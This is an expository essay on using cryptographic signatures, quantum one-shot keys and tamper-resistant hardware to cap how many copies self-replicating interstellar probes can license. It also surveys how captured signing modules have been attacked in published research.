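In 1979, Leslie Lamport described a signing key that is safe to use only once. The signer prepares 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes a hash of each number. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to 256 bits and, for each bit, reveals one secret from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published hashes.

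Ralph Merkle found a way to put many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which is the public key for the whole tree. Each signature includes the one-time key's number and the hashes that connect that key to the top of the tree (ten hashes for a tree of 1,024 keys).

LMS and XMSS, which NIST approved in its 2020 recommendation SP 800-208, work this way with a more compact type of one-time key. A single LMS tree can hold from 32 to about 33.5 million keys. If the origin gave a station a tree of 1,024 keys, an honest station would stop after 1,024 licences.

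The station must keep a record of which keys it has used. Suppose it has used 412 keys when a fault forces it to restore a backup from when it had used 400. It will then sign its next twelve licences with keys 401 to 412, which it has already used. With Lamport's keys, a second signature from the same key reveals both secrets in about 128 of the 256 pairs. After four signatures, only about 32 pairs still have a hidden secret, and a forger needs to try about four billion messages to find one that can be signed with the revealed secrets. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes. Reuse is more dangerous with the compact keys in LMS and XMSS, and NIST warns that two signatures from one of them can be enough for a forgery.

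A dishonest station can reuse keys on purpose. It could sign a thousand different licences with key 412, and a verifier that sees only one of them will accept it. The tree limits how many one-time keys exist, but not how often the station can use each one. As with an exceeded copy budget, only a machine that compares two of the licences can detect the fraud. NIST therefore requires signers to keep these keys in hardware that doesn't export them.

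Some electronic cash systems use a similar leak to deter double spending, since anyone who spends the same coin twice reveals a secret key. Krenn (2022) points out in *Single-Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts* that double use may be hard to detect and that somebody must then undo its consequences. The threat of exposure may not deter a captured probe, and an extra probe may have left for another star before anyone notices the double use.

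Krenn's own solution is a shared public ledger. The owner of a key publishes a small program on the ledger that permits one signature. When the delegate signs, the program records a hash of the message and locks itself, and verifiers accept only the recorded message. This prevents double use if every verifier can read the current ledger. A verifier at another star would have to query the ledger and wait for the answer, just as it would with a single signing station.

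### Keys that protect the past

Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a signature scheme in 1999 in which the private key changes at regular intervals while the public key stays the same. The signer updates the private key by squaring it. In an example with small numbers, the signer starts with 2, and in each period squares the current secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. The secrets are 2, 4, 16 and 25, and one more squaring gives 9, which goes into the public key. The signer deletes each secret after computing the next.

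A thief who steals the 16 can easily compute the 25, but he needs a square root in this arithmetic to get back to the 4. With numbers of six hundred digits, finding that root is as hard as factoring the modulus, and the signer discards the factors at the start. Cryptographers call such a scheme forward-secure. A quantum computer could break this version, but XMSS gets the same protection from hash functions.

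Forward security would make it easier for the origin to recover from a theft. After the DigiNotar break-in, nobody could separate genuine certificates from false ones, so honest customers lost theirs too. If a thief captures a forward-secure station in the year 5000, he can't sign licences dated 4900, so probes licensed before the capture can keep their licences. Somebody still has to establish the date of the capture, and the protection fails if the station was dishonest and kept its old secrets.

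The scheme doesn't protect later keys, because an honest station must be able to compute them and a thief can do the same. It also doesn't limit the number of signatures within a period. Even if a station changed its key after every signature instead of every year, a thief could still sign many licences with the current key before moving to the next.

### Counters and one-time memories

A signing module can enforce a limit by adding one to an internal counter before each signature and stopping once the counter reaches the maximum. To make the count irreversible, the module could burn out one of a thousand fuses each time, much as Ellery's machine removes a memory cell before it copies itself. But the key is separate from the fuses, so anyone who extracts it can sign without burning any.

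In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum tied the limit more closely to the secret by proposing one-time programs, which can run on only one input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the device these programs rely on, a one-time memory that contains two secrets. When the user asks for one, the device outputs it and destroys itself, so the other is lost.

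One-time memories suit Lamport's signatures. If a module stores each of the 256 pairs of secrets in a separate one-time memory, its holder can read only one secret from each pair, which is just enough to sign one message. A module with 1,000 such sets could sign 1,000 licences.

The device holds both secrets until someone reads it, so anyone who can open it without triggering the destruction gets both. Gupte and colleagues say the method rests on "shaky grounds" for this reason. The manufacturer also knows both secrets, at least when it loads them. If a probe builds the one-time memories for its children, it can keep a copy of every secret, so the origin would have to make the devices itself.

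### Signing modules as a limited stock

The origin could make every signing module itself, send a fixed number with the first probes, and set all verifiers to reject keys from any other module. The modules would then be "vitamins", as in Freitas and Merkle's list of safeguards, and their semiconductors would be hard for a probe to make.

Before launch, the origin would sign a certificate for the public key in each module. A new probe's verifier would start the probe only if it contained a certified module that proved it held the matching private key, for example by signing a random number. Each module would then serve as the licence for one probe, and no probe would need authority to license others. A parent could divide 1,000 modules among its children, but it couldn't give 998 of them to each of 50 children.

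The number of modules would limit how many probes could operate at once, since a factory could move a module from a broken probe to a new one. At 100 grams each, modules for 100 billion probes would weigh 10 million tonnes, almost as much as Freitas's entire fuelled probe. His 443-tonne seed could carry about 4.4 million of these modules if it carried nothing else. If each module weighed one gram, the full stock would still weigh 100,000 tonnes, far too much for a single seed.

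A smaller stock would run out. If each probe divides its modules between two children, a million modules last for about 20 generations. New modules shipped at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to travel 1,000 light years, while a new certificate would take 1,000. If a first-generation probe failed on the way, half the stock would also be lost.

The last modules might spend more than 10,000 years in storage before use. Manufacturers typically rate flash memory to keep its data for ten or twenty years, so the modules would need something more durable, such as the magnetic core memory in Ellery's design. The limit would hold only while the private keys stayed inside the modules, because anyone who extracted a key could start any number of probes with it.

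### Why signing can use up a quantum key

Quantum physics offers a way to make a key that even its holder can't copy. No physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and reading a quantum state generally changes it. *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures* (Ben-David and Sattath, 2023) uses these facts to make signing tokens. The owner of an ordinary private key creates the tokens, and each can sign one message. *Quantum Prudent Contracts with Applications to Bitcoin* (Sattath, 2022) gives the general guarantee that a person with ℓ tokens can't produce ℓ + 1 different signed messages. A thief who captured a station with 100 tokens could therefore sign at most 100 licences.

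Anyone with the ordinary key can make more tokens, so the key would have to stay at the origin. The tokens could travel with the probes, or the origin could use the method in Shmueli's *Semi-Quantum Tokenized Signatures*, which is designed for a sender without quantum equipment. The receiver makes the token, and the two sides need only ordinary communication. The origin would not have to send quantum states between stars, but a distant region would still have to wait for the origin's messages.

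Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures in 2020. With them, any machine with a quantum computer can make its own key pair, in which the public key is an ordinary number and the private key is a quantum state. Even the machine that made the pair can't sign two messages with it. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) treats one-shot signatures and signing tokens as two forms of one scheme that differ in whether making a token requires a secret.

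A tiny example shows why the key runs out. Suppose the private key is a combination, or superposition, of four strings:

0011, 0110, 1001, 1100

The holder doesn't know these strings. To sign the bit 1, it uses a quantum search to shift the superposition onto the two strings that start with 1, then measures it. The result is one of them at random, say 1100, which is the signature. The verifier checks it with a program that tests whether a string belongs to the set for this public key. The holder now has only 1100, which is ordinary data. To sign the bit 0 as well, it would need 0011 or 0110, but the measurement has removed them from the superposition.

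The holder could guess a string in the set if strings were only four bits long, but guessing would be hopeless in a realistic scheme, where a set might contain 2^384 strings scattered among 2^32,896 possibilities.

The holder can't make the same key twice either. To create a key, it prepares a superposition of all possible inputs to a special hash function, computes the hash, and measures only the hash. The measured value becomes the public key, and the remaining superposition of inputs that hash to that value becomes the private key. Repeating the procedure will almost certainly produce a different public key.

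Signing must also involve chance. In the earlier RSA example, the message 2790 always gave the signature 65. Gupte and colleagues explain that if a quantum program always gives the same answer, its user can read the answer without disturbing the program, run the computation backwards and start again with another message. A one-shot key avoids this because each message has many valid signatures, and measurement gives one of them at random.

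### A one-shot chain for a family of probes

One-shot keys can enforce a copy budget if each parent uses its only signature on a complete list of its children. We propose the following design.

Suppose probe P has a budget of 1,000 copies and wants two children. It first builds their signing modules, which generate one-shot key pairs and give P the public keys. P then signs a single message:

- Child 1: public key, design H, star 412, budget 499
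- Child 2: public key, design H, star 415, budget 499

Each child's verifier reads the whole list and adds up the number of children and their budgets. The total is 2 + 499 + 499 = 1,000, which matches P's budget, so the list is valid. If P tried to give a budget of 998 copies to each of 50 children, it would need either one list whose total was far too high or several conflicting lists, and its key can sign only one list. The same rule applies to the children's own lists, so P can't have more than 1,000 descendants.

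Checking the total is as important as limiting the key to one signature. A one-shot key can sign a list of a million names as easily as a list of two, and a verifier that didn't check the total would accept the longer list.

P could still build extra machines and give each a copy of child 1's papers. Those machines wouldn't have child 1's quantum key, so they couldn't license any children, and an honest verifier could refuse to start them. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) explains that one-shot keys can serve as a form of quantum money, which lets anyone check a state against its serial number. A verifier could use this check to confirm that the key was present without using it up.

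P might not know all its children in advance, because a slow factory builds them centuries apart and a star that looks suitable may turn out not to be. Morimae and colleagues describe a chain in which each one-time key signs a message together with the public key of its successor. P could use this method to sign for child 1 with a budget of 499 and assign the remaining 500 copies to a new key of its own. The new key could later sign for child 2 in the same way. The chain would gain one link per child, and P would have to keep a quantum key until it finished making children.

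In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose a delegation chain in which each party signs its own message with a one-shot key and then authorizes the next party with an ordinary quantum-resistant signature. They say no party can exceed its authority. But the ordinary key can sign more than once, so as they describe it, a dishonest party could authorize several successors. To prevent this, the message each party signs with its one-shot key has to include the successor's public key. Shmueli and Zhandry do this when they use one-shot keys to transfer quantum money. Alice signs Bob's public key with her one-shot key. Signing destroys her key, and only Bob can spend the money next.

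A probe can't back up its one-shot key, so if the key fails before P signs, P's entire budget is lost. P's parent could reduce this risk by, for example, certifying nine one-shot keys for P and requiring signatures from any five. P could then lose four keys and still sign its list. It couldn't sign two conflicting lists, because any two groups of five share at least one key, which can sign only once. If only three signatures were required, P could divide the nine keys into three groups and sign three different lists.

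### Constructions and their assumptions

One-shot signatures had no valid security proof for several years. Amos and colleagues published a proof in 2020 but retracted it after another researcher found an error that appeared impossible to repair. The error didn't reveal an attack on the scheme. In 2025, Shmueli and Zhandry gave the first construction with a proof under widely studied assumptions.

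The proof assumes that it is hard to solve a large set of linear equations in which every result is slightly wrong, a problem called learning with errors. It also requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs went in. One-shot signatures need this because every probe must be able to run the programs that create and check keys without anyone discovering the secret inside them. Anyone who knew that secret could find the hidden strings and sign as often as they liked. The origin would have to generate the secret, scramble the programs and then destroy the secret or guard it as carefully as the root key.

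Physics provides only part of the protection. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues, 2025) places one-shot signatures among the methods that resist only attackers with limited computing power. A mathematical discovery 5,000 years after launch could make every one-shot key in the fleet reusable, even though nobody could clone a quantum state.

*A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) reduced the size of the keys. The number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) grows with the square of the security level, rather than the fourth power as in the earlier scheme, and an honest signer always succeeds. The improvement comes from signing a whole message at once instead of bit by bit.

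Muraleedharan and colleagues, who work at the quantum technology companies BTQ and QPerfect, have since worked out the individual quantum operations. By their formulas, a key at the common 128-bit security level would need about 33,000 qubits. The public key and the signature would each be about 4 kilobytes, so a chain of 24 links would take up roughly 200 kilobytes, similar to a chain that uses SLH-DSA. Their settings protect against the most likely attacks. The more cautious settings that Shmueli and Zhandry recommend would make everything about eight times larger.

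Their design leaves out the obfuscation because even the best current method would make the programs too large. They also simplified key creation and found that this lets an attacker produce two private keys for the same public key. Obfuscation alone doesn't prevent the attack, so the simplified version needs another safeguard. The flaw would be fatal for a probe fleet, because a parent with two such keys could sign two conflicting lists of children.

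### An experiment in Vienna

Physicists have already demonstrated a simpler kind of one-time delegation. In *Probabilistic one-time programs using quantum entanglement*, Roehsner, Kettlewell and colleagues (2020) let one party authorize another to sign one message on its behalf. They sent photons between two university buildings in Vienna through about 650 metres of optical fibre.

Alice's equipment produced pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked. It measured one photon of each pair and sent the other to Bob. Alice's result corresponded to a tiny program that takes one bit and outputs one bit. Bob's equipment randomly made one of two possible measurements, which ran the program on a random input. In theory, the output is correct about 85 per cent of the time. Bob can't then run the program on the other input, because his first measurement has changed the photon.

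Alice and Bob recorded their results in a table for later use. When Bob wanted to sign, he hashed his message to 224 bits. Alice offered him rows from the table that contained the programs she needed, and he accepted a row if its random input matched the bit he wanted to sign. They deleted every row they had considered. Each bit went through 1,000 programs, so the signature was 224,000 bits long. Alice accepted the signature if at least about 77.5 per cent of the outputs for each bit were correct.

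The team calculated that an honest Bob would succeed 99.87 per cent of the time. A Bob who tried to sign a second message as well would succeed at most 0.11 per cent of the time, even if the hashes of the two messages differed in only one bit. An honest Bob met Alice's threshold in all 50 test runs. The runs didn't include attempts to cheat, so the figure for cheating comes from theory.

The design needs no long-term quantum storage because Alice and Bob measure the photons immediately and store only ordinary data. But signing takes an average of 18 rounds of messages between them, which would take 36,000 years at a distance of 1,000 light years. A larger table would reduce the number of rounds, but Alice would still have to take part in every signature and check it herself. A probe that could wait for her to do this could ask the origin for a licence instead.

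### Storing a quantum key for centuries

A child's one-shot key has to last through the child's first flight, because the parent signs the child's public key before launch. In the example with 10-light-year hops, that flight takes 100 years. *Practical quantum tokens* (2026), a review of the field, notes that conventional tokens must include some form of quantum memory. *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (Genovese and Stambler, 2025) reports that some technologies can preserve a quantum state for more than ten hours, though only at extremely low temperatures. The 100-year flight is almost 90,000 times as long as ten hours.

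A one-shot key is harder to preserve than a single qubit. If each of 33,000 qubits had an error about once every ten hours, an error would occur somewhere in the key about once a second. Engineers would have to spread each qubit's information over many physical qubits and constantly find and correct errors. Such a memory could in principle last indefinitely, but its cooling, power supply and control system would have to run without a serious interruption for the entire flight, whereas a flash chip can store data with the power off.

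A probe could replace its key regularly so that no single state has to last as long. It would generate a new key pair and use the old key to sign the new public key, together with the unused budget. If it did this once a year, it would need 100 replacements per flight, which would add about 0.8 megabytes to its chain. The probe would still need a working quantum computer throughout the journey, and one failed replacement could destroy its authority to make copies.

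Genovese and Stambler's own scheme needs only simple quantum equipment. Their one-time memory consists of a set of separate qubits and a tamper-resistant chip that holds two secrets. Each secret requires a different measurement of the qubits, and the chip releases it only if the results match the chip's records. After either measurement, the qubits can no longer unlock the other secret. The scheme would avoid the 33,000-qubit superposition and the obfuscation, but the holder must still store qubits until it signs, and anyone who can open the chip can read both secrets.

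Morimae and colleagues offer a different safeguard for a station that is about to shut down. Their quantum key can sign many messages, and its holder can later destroy it and produce a certificate proving that the holder can no longer sign. The security proof assumes only that learning with errors is hard, and it doesn't need obfuscation. The origin could use the certificate to confirm that a retired station hadn't kept its key, but it couldn't force a captured station to give the key up.

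### Key-fire: keys that can spread but can't travel by radio

Some quantum states are easy to copy but can't be written down as ordinary data with any reasonable amount of computing. Cryptographers call them quantum fire, because a flame can light another flame but can't be sent in a letter. *Public-Key Quantum Fire and Key-Fire From Classical Oracles* (Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli, 2025) extended the idea to key-fire, in which the state also works as a key, for example to sign messages. The holder can back up the key and preserve it by copying it repeatedly.

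Key-fire doesn't limit the number of signatures, but it would help a probe fleet because a thief couldn't transmit a stolen key by radio. He would have to carry the quantum state to another star, or use entangled particles that he had already placed there. At a tenth of the speed of light, the stolen key would take 1,000 years to travel 100 light years, and a radio warning sent when it left would arrive 900 years earlier. But the thief could sign false licences at the captured station and transmit those, because the signatures are ordinary data.

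The proof of key-fire assumes that everyone can run certain ideal programs but nobody can see how they work. Huang and Vaikuntanathan found a gap in the proof and closed it with their own one-shot scheme. In practice, obfuscated programs would have to replace the ideal ones, and nobody has proved that the result would be secure.

A variation called torch-fire limits who can copy a state. *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second quantum key, the torch, which a holder needs to copy a flame. A torch can be reused to copy any number of flames, but an attacker with m torches can't enable more than m separate parties to make copies if those parties can't communicate. If the same method worked for signing keys, the origin could send out ten torches and ensure that no more than ten isolated stations could create new key holders, although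 each station could create any number of them. The paper leaves that extension as an open problem, and its proof relies on the same kind of ideal programs as key-fire.

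## How a captured probe could extract or use its key

Quantum keys that nobody can copy are far beyond present engineering, so a probe built with known technology would carry an ordinary private key, perhaps 32 bytes long, inside its signing module. A captor can get the key out of the module and copy it (extraction), or leave it there and make the module sign improper licences (use in place).

### Signatures without the key

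A signing module receives a request from the probe's main computer, runs a few checks and returns a signature. A captor who controls the main computer can send false requests in the same form as genuine ones. The intruder at DigiNotar obtained signatures this way without taking the company's keys out of their hardware.

On its own, the module can count its signatures and refuse any design hash that isn't on its list. But it can't confirm that a child probe matches its design or is at star 412, because it relies on the main computer for that information.

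A captor who uses the key without extracting it needs the captured module for every signature. If he has also captured a factory 20 light years away, that factory must send each new child's public key to the module and wait 40 years for a signed licence. This is the same delay that led the origin to delegate. If he extracts the key, he can radio it to the factory, which can then sign for itself. At one bit per second, the transmission lasts a little over four minutes.

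| | Use in place | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What the captor must control | The probe's software | The inside of the signing module, or a flaw in it |
| Number of signatures | As many as the module's counter allows | Unlimited |
| Where he can sign | In the captured probe | Wherever he can send the key |
| If he loses the probe | He can't sign any more licences | He can keep signing |

A captor can often get most of the benefits of extracting the key from a single signature. He can invent a child probe, generate a key pair for it on his own computer, and have the module sign its licence. Distant verifiers can't tell that the child doesn't exist, so if the licence lets it license others, the captor now has a valid signing key outside any protective hardware.

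The invented child uses up one link of the chain's depth and part of the copy budget, so the original key would still be somewhat more useful. A key that may license only childless probes doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a fleet that accepts only the origin's own signing modules.

### How hardware protects a key

Navies used to weight their code books so they would sink, and printed cipher settings in water-soluble ink. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) point out in *Tamper Resistance* that these precautions depended on an alert operator and surprise attacks often defeated them. Later designs erase the key automatically. For example, banks checked PINs with security modules built as small safes, with switches that cut power to the memory holding the keys when someone opened the lid.

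IBM developed a stronger package called µABYSS, which has four layers of fine wire wound around the processor, memory and battery, all set in hard epoxy. Cutting through the package is likely to break a wire or cause a short circuit, and the sensors can then trigger erasure.

Cutting the power doesn't erase a key at once. According to Anderson and Kuhn, some memory chips keep their contents for many seconds at room temperature, and for minutes or hours when very cold. A probe in deep space should therefore overwrite its key as well as cut the power.

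Another type of module uses a physical unclonable function and stores no key while it is switched off. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between the transistors on a chip. These differences make most memory cells settle to the same value, 0 or 1, each time the power comes on. The module uses error-correcting data to correct the few values that change, then turns the pattern into a key.

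Opening the chip may disturb the pattern, and there is nothing to read when the power is off. But the key must be present in the chip during signing, so someone who can observe the running chip may still find it. The pattern may also change with age. Anderson and Kuhn report that a cell that holds the same bit for a long time can come to favour a particular value at power-up. Over centuries, enough cells might change to make the key unrecoverable.

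The US government's standard for protective hardware is FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It builds on ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology* (2020), which covers settings from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarizes the physical requirements for each security level.

| Level | Physical protection |
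|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a response when someone opens a cover or door, and protection from direct probing. The maker must also protect the module from abnormal temperatures and voltages or test how it behaves under them |
| 4 | An envelope that detects tampering and responds to it, protection from abnormal temperatures and voltages, and measures against deliberately induced faults |

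A probe would need at least level 4, since it would be physically unprotected at another star. But a laboratory can test a module only against attacks it knows about. NIST scheduled certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to its historical list after 21 September 2026, about 25 years after that standard appeared. A probe on a 100-year flight would arrive with a module certified against attacks known a century earlier.

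### The record on Earth

Anderson and Kuhn used an IBM scheme that divides attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and found that even clever outsiders could break good commercial hardware. A European signals agency had called the Dallas DS5000 series the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke one, the DS5002FP, in a student laboratory with less than three months' work. A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that no chip can keep its contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

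More recent attacks have targeted security keys and confidential-computing processors. A security key is a small device that proves its owner's identity by signing a challenge. A confidential-computing processor runs programs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, meant to keep data secret even from the computer's operator. It also signs attestations, statements about the hardware and the code running on it. The attestation key is much like a probe's delegated key, since strangers rely on its signatures and the machine's operator may be dishonest.

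| Attack | Device | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 1996 | Dallas DS5002FP processor | The device itself | About $300 | All the secrets of some pay-TV systems |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | YubiKey 5 security keys | The device itself | Roughly $11,000 | The private signing key |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD servers | A memory module | $10 | Possible access to protected data |
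| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | The server's hardware | Under $1,000 | The attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | The server's hardware and operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
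| BadFuse, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan servers | Control of the host's software | None beyond the server | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

The four server attacks from 2024 and 2025, BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all interfered with the memory outside the processor. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. WireTap recovered the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SecurityWeek gives the cost of BadRAM, and its *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap.

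Estimates of what an attack costs can be far too high. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for the equipment to watch a server's memory traffic. They did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. An origin that relied on attacks being expensive could make the same mistake, and could not replace the hardware afterwards.

These attacks exploit designs that trade security for memory capacity. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from an earlier design, which Intel abandoned to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The device Kuhn attacked in 1996 also kept encrypted data in outside memory because its protected package had too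 little room. A signing module can avoid this trade-off because it needs so little memory that everything fits on one chip.

The EUCLEAK flaw is a closer comparison because the chip in a YubiKey has the same main task as a signing module. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the flaw as a subtle, long-standing leak in an Infineon chip that many other devices also use. The chip leaked information through its electromagnetic emissions, and an attacker who recovered the key could clone the device. YubiKeys with newer firmware don't have the flaw, but owners can't update the firmware on older ones. It might also be impossible to update the firmware on probes that had already left home.

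A captor may be able to extract a probe's key using software alone. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of an AMD server processor this way. AMD had designed the chip so that its attestation key changed with each security version and old firmware could not compute the newer keys. But Shen and Qin got old firmware to run their own code by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. They then found that the chip prevented software from reading some critical settings but not from changing them. With the root secret, they could forge attestations for any firmware version. A captor who controls a probe's software can already use its key in place, and a similar flaw could let them extract it.

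Counters can fail too. *Hello Again* (2026) examines flash-memory chips with counters that should only increase. Laptops use these counters to detect when someone has restored an old state. The paper describes a leak of the secret key that protects the counter in one manufacturer's chips. It also finds a weakness in how AMD uses such counters, which an attacker can exploit even if the memory chip has no flaw. A limit on signatures is therefore safer if the counter is on the same chip as the signing key.

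### The missing guard

The companies that make these processors mostly leave it to others to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures to TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the product's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) states that the security model assumes whoever hosts the machine will not attack the chip.

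The usual defence is to keep the machine in a guarded building. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, and suggests that cloud providers' tightly controlled data centres could qualify. But a signature doesn't reveal who controls the building, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestations contain no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks. Likewise, an honest probe that checks a licence from another star can't tell who controls the signing module there.

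For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks watched the computer room and controlled service visits, so they could accept a module that a dishonest engineer might defeat over two visits. A probe's captor has as much unsupervised access as he wants. At 1,000 light years, he would have time for eight thousand consecutive projects as long as Kuhn's before an order could arrive from home.

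The captor also has the module's complete design, because the probe's tape holds the instructions for building a child's signing module. Shen and Qin had to work out the design of AMD's chip. Researchers in Cambridge reverse engineered an Intel 80386 processor in two weeks, and Anderson and Kuhn say that reverse engineering a chip correctly usually takes about six samples. The captor could use the probe's factory to make thousands of blank modules and destroy them in practice before touching the one that holds the key.

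This advantage is smaller if the origin made the signing modules at home. The tape wouldn't contain their design, and each failed attempt would use up a module that the captor couldn't replace. He could still open the ones the captured probe had in stock.

Tamper sensors also need power for as long as the key remains valuable. In 1996, according to Anderson and Kuhn, a small lithium cell could preserve a 128-kilobyte memory chip for a decade, with a current under a millionth of an ampere. At 3 volts, the chip would use about 26 watt-hours in 1,000 years, roughly what two phone batteries hold. A source that lasts that long is harder to find. After 1,000 years, plutonium-238, which powers many deep-space missions, would produce less than a thousandth of its original heat, while americium-241 would produce about a fifth.

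If the module's memory keeps data without power, the captor can wait until the tamper sensors stop working and then read the key. Magnetic core memory would therefore be a poor choice here, although it suits long storage in other ways. If the memory needs power, or the module erases itself when its reserve runs low, waiting does not help him. But then a long power failure would also destroy the key of a probe that had not been captured.

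### When the parent makes the module

A captor who controls a parent probe's factory can prepare an attack before the child's key exists, because the parent makes the child's signing module. The captor could add a hidden connection for reading the key, leave out some tamper sensors, or disable the code that erases the key. The AMD primer lists the absence of manufacturer backdoors among the things users must trust, and the security of a child's key depends on the same assumption about its parent.

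A weakened random number generator would be especially hard to detect because the resulting public key would look normal. Suppose a generator should produce 256 random bits, but the parent has secretly fixed 224 of them. The module can then generate only about 4.3 billion keys, few enough for the parent to try them all until it finds the one that matches the child's public key. The parent could do this even if the child generated its key decades later at another star.

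At first, the parent gains little from knowing the child's key, because it has already signed the child's licence and the child's authority can't exceed the parent's. The stolen key becomes useful if the parent runs out of signatures or if a regional station later gives the child more authority under the same key. A parent that had built every member of a signing group could also recover all their shares and sign alone.

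An honest parent can create the same danger if its factory keeps records of its children's secrets, because anyone who later captures the parent will find them. For the same reason, a parent shouldn't record the power-up pattern of a child's physical unclonable function while testing the chip.

### How far the safeguards hold

Erasure is most effective against a captor who has only one module and no chance to practise. It does not stop him from using the key in place. Designers of American nuclear weapons assumed that a government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one that worked, and a captor could treat probes the same way. If erasure succeeds 99 per cent of the time and he captures 50 probes, he has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one key. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but he would probably improve with each one.

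Very sensitive sensors also destroy keys by mistake. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcards with a circuit that detected an abnormally slow clock, a sign of tampering. It caused so many false alarms when the cards powered up that their operating system stopped using it. If a probe's sensors raised a false alarm once every 1,000 years on average, 45 per cent of probes would lose their keys over the 600 years of one flight and one construction. A nearby station could certify replacement keys within decades, but the origin would need 2,000 years.

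Anderson and Kuhn knew of only one kind of package designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access, the sensors used to verify arms treaties. For a test ban treaty, engineers put seismometers in a steel tube in a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. A probe could bury its signing module in a moon and erase the key if digging started. However, the treaty sensors were backed up by random inspections, and a captor who controls the probe's software can use the key without digging up the module.

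If the child generates its key only after it is built, the parent can't copy the key during construction. But the parent could still learn the key if it has weakened the generator or hidden a connection in the module. The child could mix in random numbers from an independent machine at its destination, delivered by direct contact so that the parent couldn't intercept them. The child would then need a certificate for its new key. If its old key signs the certificate, a parent that knows the old key can certify a rival key. A regional station would have to certify the new key instead, and it would need some reason to trust the child's hardware.

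Inspection by a probe from another lineage could provide that reason. Thoroughly examining a chip tends to destroy it, so the inspector would have to work from samples. In a scheme we devised, the parent builds ten modules, and the inspector chooses nine at random and takes them apart. The tenth goes into the child. If the parent alters one module, it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting that module into the child and a 9 in 10 chance of being caught. If it alters more than one, the inspector is certain to take apart at least one of them.

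These odds assume that the inspector recognises every alteration. Anderson and Kuhn had heard of chips with parts that looked like transistors but were only connections, though they say the Cambridge techniques could detect them. The inspector must also watch the tenth module until it is sealed inside the child, or the parent could swap it. If the inspector has to come from another star, only a slow factory could wait for the visit. Inspection also fails if the same party has captured both lineages.

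It may be simpler to give the child two signing modules from unrelated factories and require a signature from each. Even with complete information about the module it built, the parent could not sign a licence alone. This small version of a group-held key protects better against extraction of the keys than against their use inside the probe, because a captor who controls the child's main computer can send the same false request to both modules.

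### What a stolen key is worth

A stolen key is valuable to a captor who needs honest probes to cooperate, but a machine that ignores licences, such as the runaway probes that Sagan and Newman feared, has no use for one.

The region in the earlier example has 50 stars and is 1,000 light years from home. A single captured factory that takes 500 years per probe can build four in the 2,000 years before an order could arrive from the origin. With the regional key, the captor could license construction at all 50 stars and get 200 probes. A limit of two copies per star would reduce that to 100.

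Honest factories would still check the design hash, so most of the probes licensed with the stolen key would be ordinary ones with working verifiers. There would be more of them than the origin wanted, and they would obey further licences signed with that key. The captor would have to build any altered machines himself.

With the key, those machines can pass as licensed probes, and only a physical inspection could expose them. Similarly, a stolen attestation key for SGX, Intel's protection system, allows an attacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", according to the WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Honest probes that recognise an unlicensed copy can refuse to work with it and warn their neighbours. If its credentials are valid, they may instead give it materials, data and a place in the region's signing group.

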